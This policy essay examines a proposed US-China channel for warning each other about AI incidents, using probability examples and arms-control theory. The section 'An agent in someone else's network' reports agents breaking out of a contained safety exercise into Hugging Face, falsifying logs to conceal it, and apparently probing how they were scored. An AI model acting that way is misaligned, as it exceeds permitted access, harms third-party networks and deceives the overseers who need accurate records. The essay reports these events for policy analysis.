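Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the new channel, or what the two governments would tell each other. Experts interviewed by VOA in the weeks before Shenzhen proposed different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought the channel would probably be used if an AI agent gained unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using other software. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyber attack that shut down a hospital.

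A low threshold would produce many messages about trivial break-ins, and officials might stop reading them carefully. If the threshold were high, the two sides would rarely use the channel, and the first message might come during an emergency, between people who had never dealt with each other. The low threshold looks better for a new channel, because routine messages would at least show whether it worked.

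Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thought any incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders. That suggests two levels, with technical staff handling most reports and the rest going quickly to the leaders. Triolo expected the channel to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions or new regulators.

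Before that, he said, each government would need a system requiring its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The 1963 hotline connected governments that controlled their own missiles. But a government can't warn its rival about a runaway commercial AI agent if the company hasn't reported the problem, and the company may not know about it.

### An agent in someone else's network

In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise that was meant to be contained. They tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data from Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. As far as is known, no government ordered either intrusion.

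OpenAI's technical report, published that August, shows that a developer can take days to realise that its agents are responsible for an attack. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI concluded only on the 20th that its agents had probably carried it out. Until then, if asked, the US government could honestly have said that it didn't know whether an American system was behind the attack.

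If a Chinese company's AI agent entered an American hospital network, or an American company's agent entered a Chinese one, security staff would see someone using stolen passwords, moving between machines and copying files. Spies do the same things, and so do saboteurs preparing an attack. The traffic might come from rented servers in a third country, so tracing it to a company in the rival state could take days.

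Identifying the company would do little to settle whether its government was involved. American officials would point out that Chinese law requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services, while Chinese officials would cite OpenAI's work for the Pentagon. Each side would have reason to suspect that the other's company was acting for its government or hiding the government's involvement.

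The agents' behaviour would also look deliberate. Investigators treat concealment as a sign of guilt because people who make innocent mistakes don't usually hide them, but an agent may conceal its actions simply because doing so helps it finish a task. Hundreds of agents working together would look even more like a planned operation. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, examined the July attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the exercise scored them. METR could reach this conclusion because it had information from inside OpenAI. A foreign victim could study only its own damaged network, while the suspect would hold the best evidence that the attack was an accident.

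A warning through the new channel would help, but a hostile government could send a false one. Suppose officials put the chance that an intrusion was deliberate at 30 percent. They expect the rival to report 80 percent of genuine accidents and to pass off 40 percent of deliberate attacks as accidents. A warning would lower their estimate to about 18 percent, and the absence of one would raise it to 56 percent. Without the channel, the estimate would have stayed at 30 percent, so a channel that one side fails to use can make a crisis worse.

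A very fast warning can increase suspicion that an intrusion was deliberate. If companies are as slow to identify their own agents as OpenAI was, perhaps only 10 percent of genuine accidents would lead to a warning on the first day. A government that had planned the intrusion could have its excuse ready by then, while an innocent one would usually still be finding out what had happened. A first-day warning would therefore raise suspicion from 30 to about 63 percent. The two governments could avoid this by agreeing that either need only say in its first message that it is investigating.

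As with earlier cyber operations, a government would probably let a single intrusion pass, and calling it an AI accident would make that easier. But attackers would learn to describe deliberate intrusions as accidents too. Governments would be least likely to believe them when the stakes were highest, such as after an intrusion into a network connected to nuclear command during a crisis over Taiwan. The July attack hit a company in OpenAI's own country, and Australia is an American ally, so these incidents show that such accidents happen but offer little evidence of how a rival would respond to one.

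### Why AI is hard to inspect

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why a treaty would be difficult. For any technology with both military and civilian uses, they ask how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart and how deeply the technology is integrated into the rest of a country's armed forces and economy. Missile silos are distinctive, so the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's silos from space. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations looks much like one that enriches it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside to check. But few such plants exist, and an inspector can visit one without learning much about the rest of the country.

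Vaynman and Volpe argue, in their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that limits on AI would be hard to verify for two reasons. Military and civilian AI systems look alike, so inspectors would have to examine them closely to catch cheating. The same systems are also used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so close inspection would expose trade secrets, military plans and weaknesses that a rival could exploit.

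Suppose a state gains 6 units by cheating undetected and loses 4 if inspectors catch it. Cheating has no expected gain once the chance of detection reaches 60 percent. Suppose also that an agreement is worth 3 units to each side. Both should sign if inspections that thorough would do 1 unit of harm by exposing secrets at an enrichment plant. If the same chance of detection would do 5 units of harm at a data centre, neither will sign, even though both would prefer that everyone complied.

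The promise of human involvement is especially hard to check. A drone that waits for a person's approval looks the same from outside as one that doesn't, and a software update could remove the approval step in minutes. The Incidents at Sea agreement didn't have this problem because the captains it restrained could see each other. Rules for AI would be easier to enforce if they covered behaviour the other side can observe. One such rule would be a promise to keep AI agents out of each other's hospitals and nuclear command networks, although a victim would still have to trace the intruder.

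Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel", a business term for a group of suppliers who coordinate instead of competing. The leading AI powers would use their control of the technology to make military systems distinguishable from civilian ones, which would make arms control more practical. They might, for instance, run military AI only in separate facilities with a distinct kind of hardware, so that inspectors could examine those facilities and leave commercial data centres alone.

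Nuclear export controls are a partial precedent. In the mid-1970s the United States and the Soviet Union joined other exporters in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and agreed on conditions for selling equipment that could help a buyer make a bomb. They cooperated despite the Cold War because neither wanted more nuclear states. Washington and Beijing may have a similar interest in keeping dangerous AI away from small groups. Trump's preference for guardrails between "the two of us" over global rules also fits a cartel better than a treaty open to everyone.

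But a cartel has to control supply, and anyone can download the open-weight models that companies in both countries release. Armed forces also want commercial AI because it improves so quickly, so keeping military and civilian AI apart would leave them with older systems. A state that secretly used its civilian models for war would gain from the separation, since its rival would be monitoring other facilities. The American chip restrictions are also meant to keep China behind, which conflicts with the cooperation a cartel needs. The proposed changes would make AI easier to regulate, but neither country yet seems willing to accept the disadvantages.

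### Whether early talks are worth having

Three researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in California, argue that the two governments should still get used to talking before they have to do it in an emergency (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, 2026). But in *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), a report for CNAS, Bill Drexel saw little prospect of meaningful cooperation with China on AI and thought it more important for the United States to keep its lead.

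In the warning example, a record of accurate reports could make a warning more reassuring. Suppose that, after years of accurate reports about small accidents, officials expect the rival to pass off only 10 percent of deliberate attacks as accidents, because a lie would now ruin a useful reputation. If the other figures stay the same, a warning would cut their suspicion from 30 percent to about 5 percent, rather than to 18 percent as before. No government could build that reputation during its first crisis. However, an attacker might report small accidents honestly for years so that its rival would believe one important lie.

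Past events partly support Drexel's view. China suspended several military channels in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 its defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In July 2024 Beijing suspended arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Beijing has tended to refuse or suspend talks when it is angry, which is when an incident channel would be most useful. Washington has done this too, postponing its secretary of state's trip to Beijing over the balloon.

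Events in November 2026 were a little more encouraging. The Shenzhen summit went ahead even though the United States had tightened its chip restrictions three days earlier and Beijing had threatened countermeasures, and Xi still called for cooperation on AI safety. Competition evidently doesn't prevent talks, but it may keep them from achieving much. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He thought cooperation was complicated by China being behind in AI but close enough to think it can catch up. He still thought talking could build confidence and help each side understand the risks.

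Drexel's doubts therefore apply more to binding limits than to an incident channel. A limit on AI development would require each side to give up something valuable and trust the other to do the same. The two sides would give up much less by warning each other about a runaway agent, although Triolo thinks the channel will last only if they can protect the sensitive information they exchange. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, suggested that the two countries start by discussing how each sees the risks and what each can do about them at home.

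Bessent seems to want both a lead and an agreement. He said competition would not affect the promise on military AI, and that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyber attacks. But a lead does not stop American agents from breaking into Chinese systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were American, and the country that builds the most capable agents and runs the most may well cause the most accidents. Even someone who cares only about staying ahead therefore has a reason to want a way to explain those accidents.

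For now the arrangement depends heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build institutions that can handle disputes without the presidents. The AI channel could face its first test of whether it can do that early in 2027. The two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January, and China could respond to the new chip rules by suspending the AI talks, as it has suspended others.
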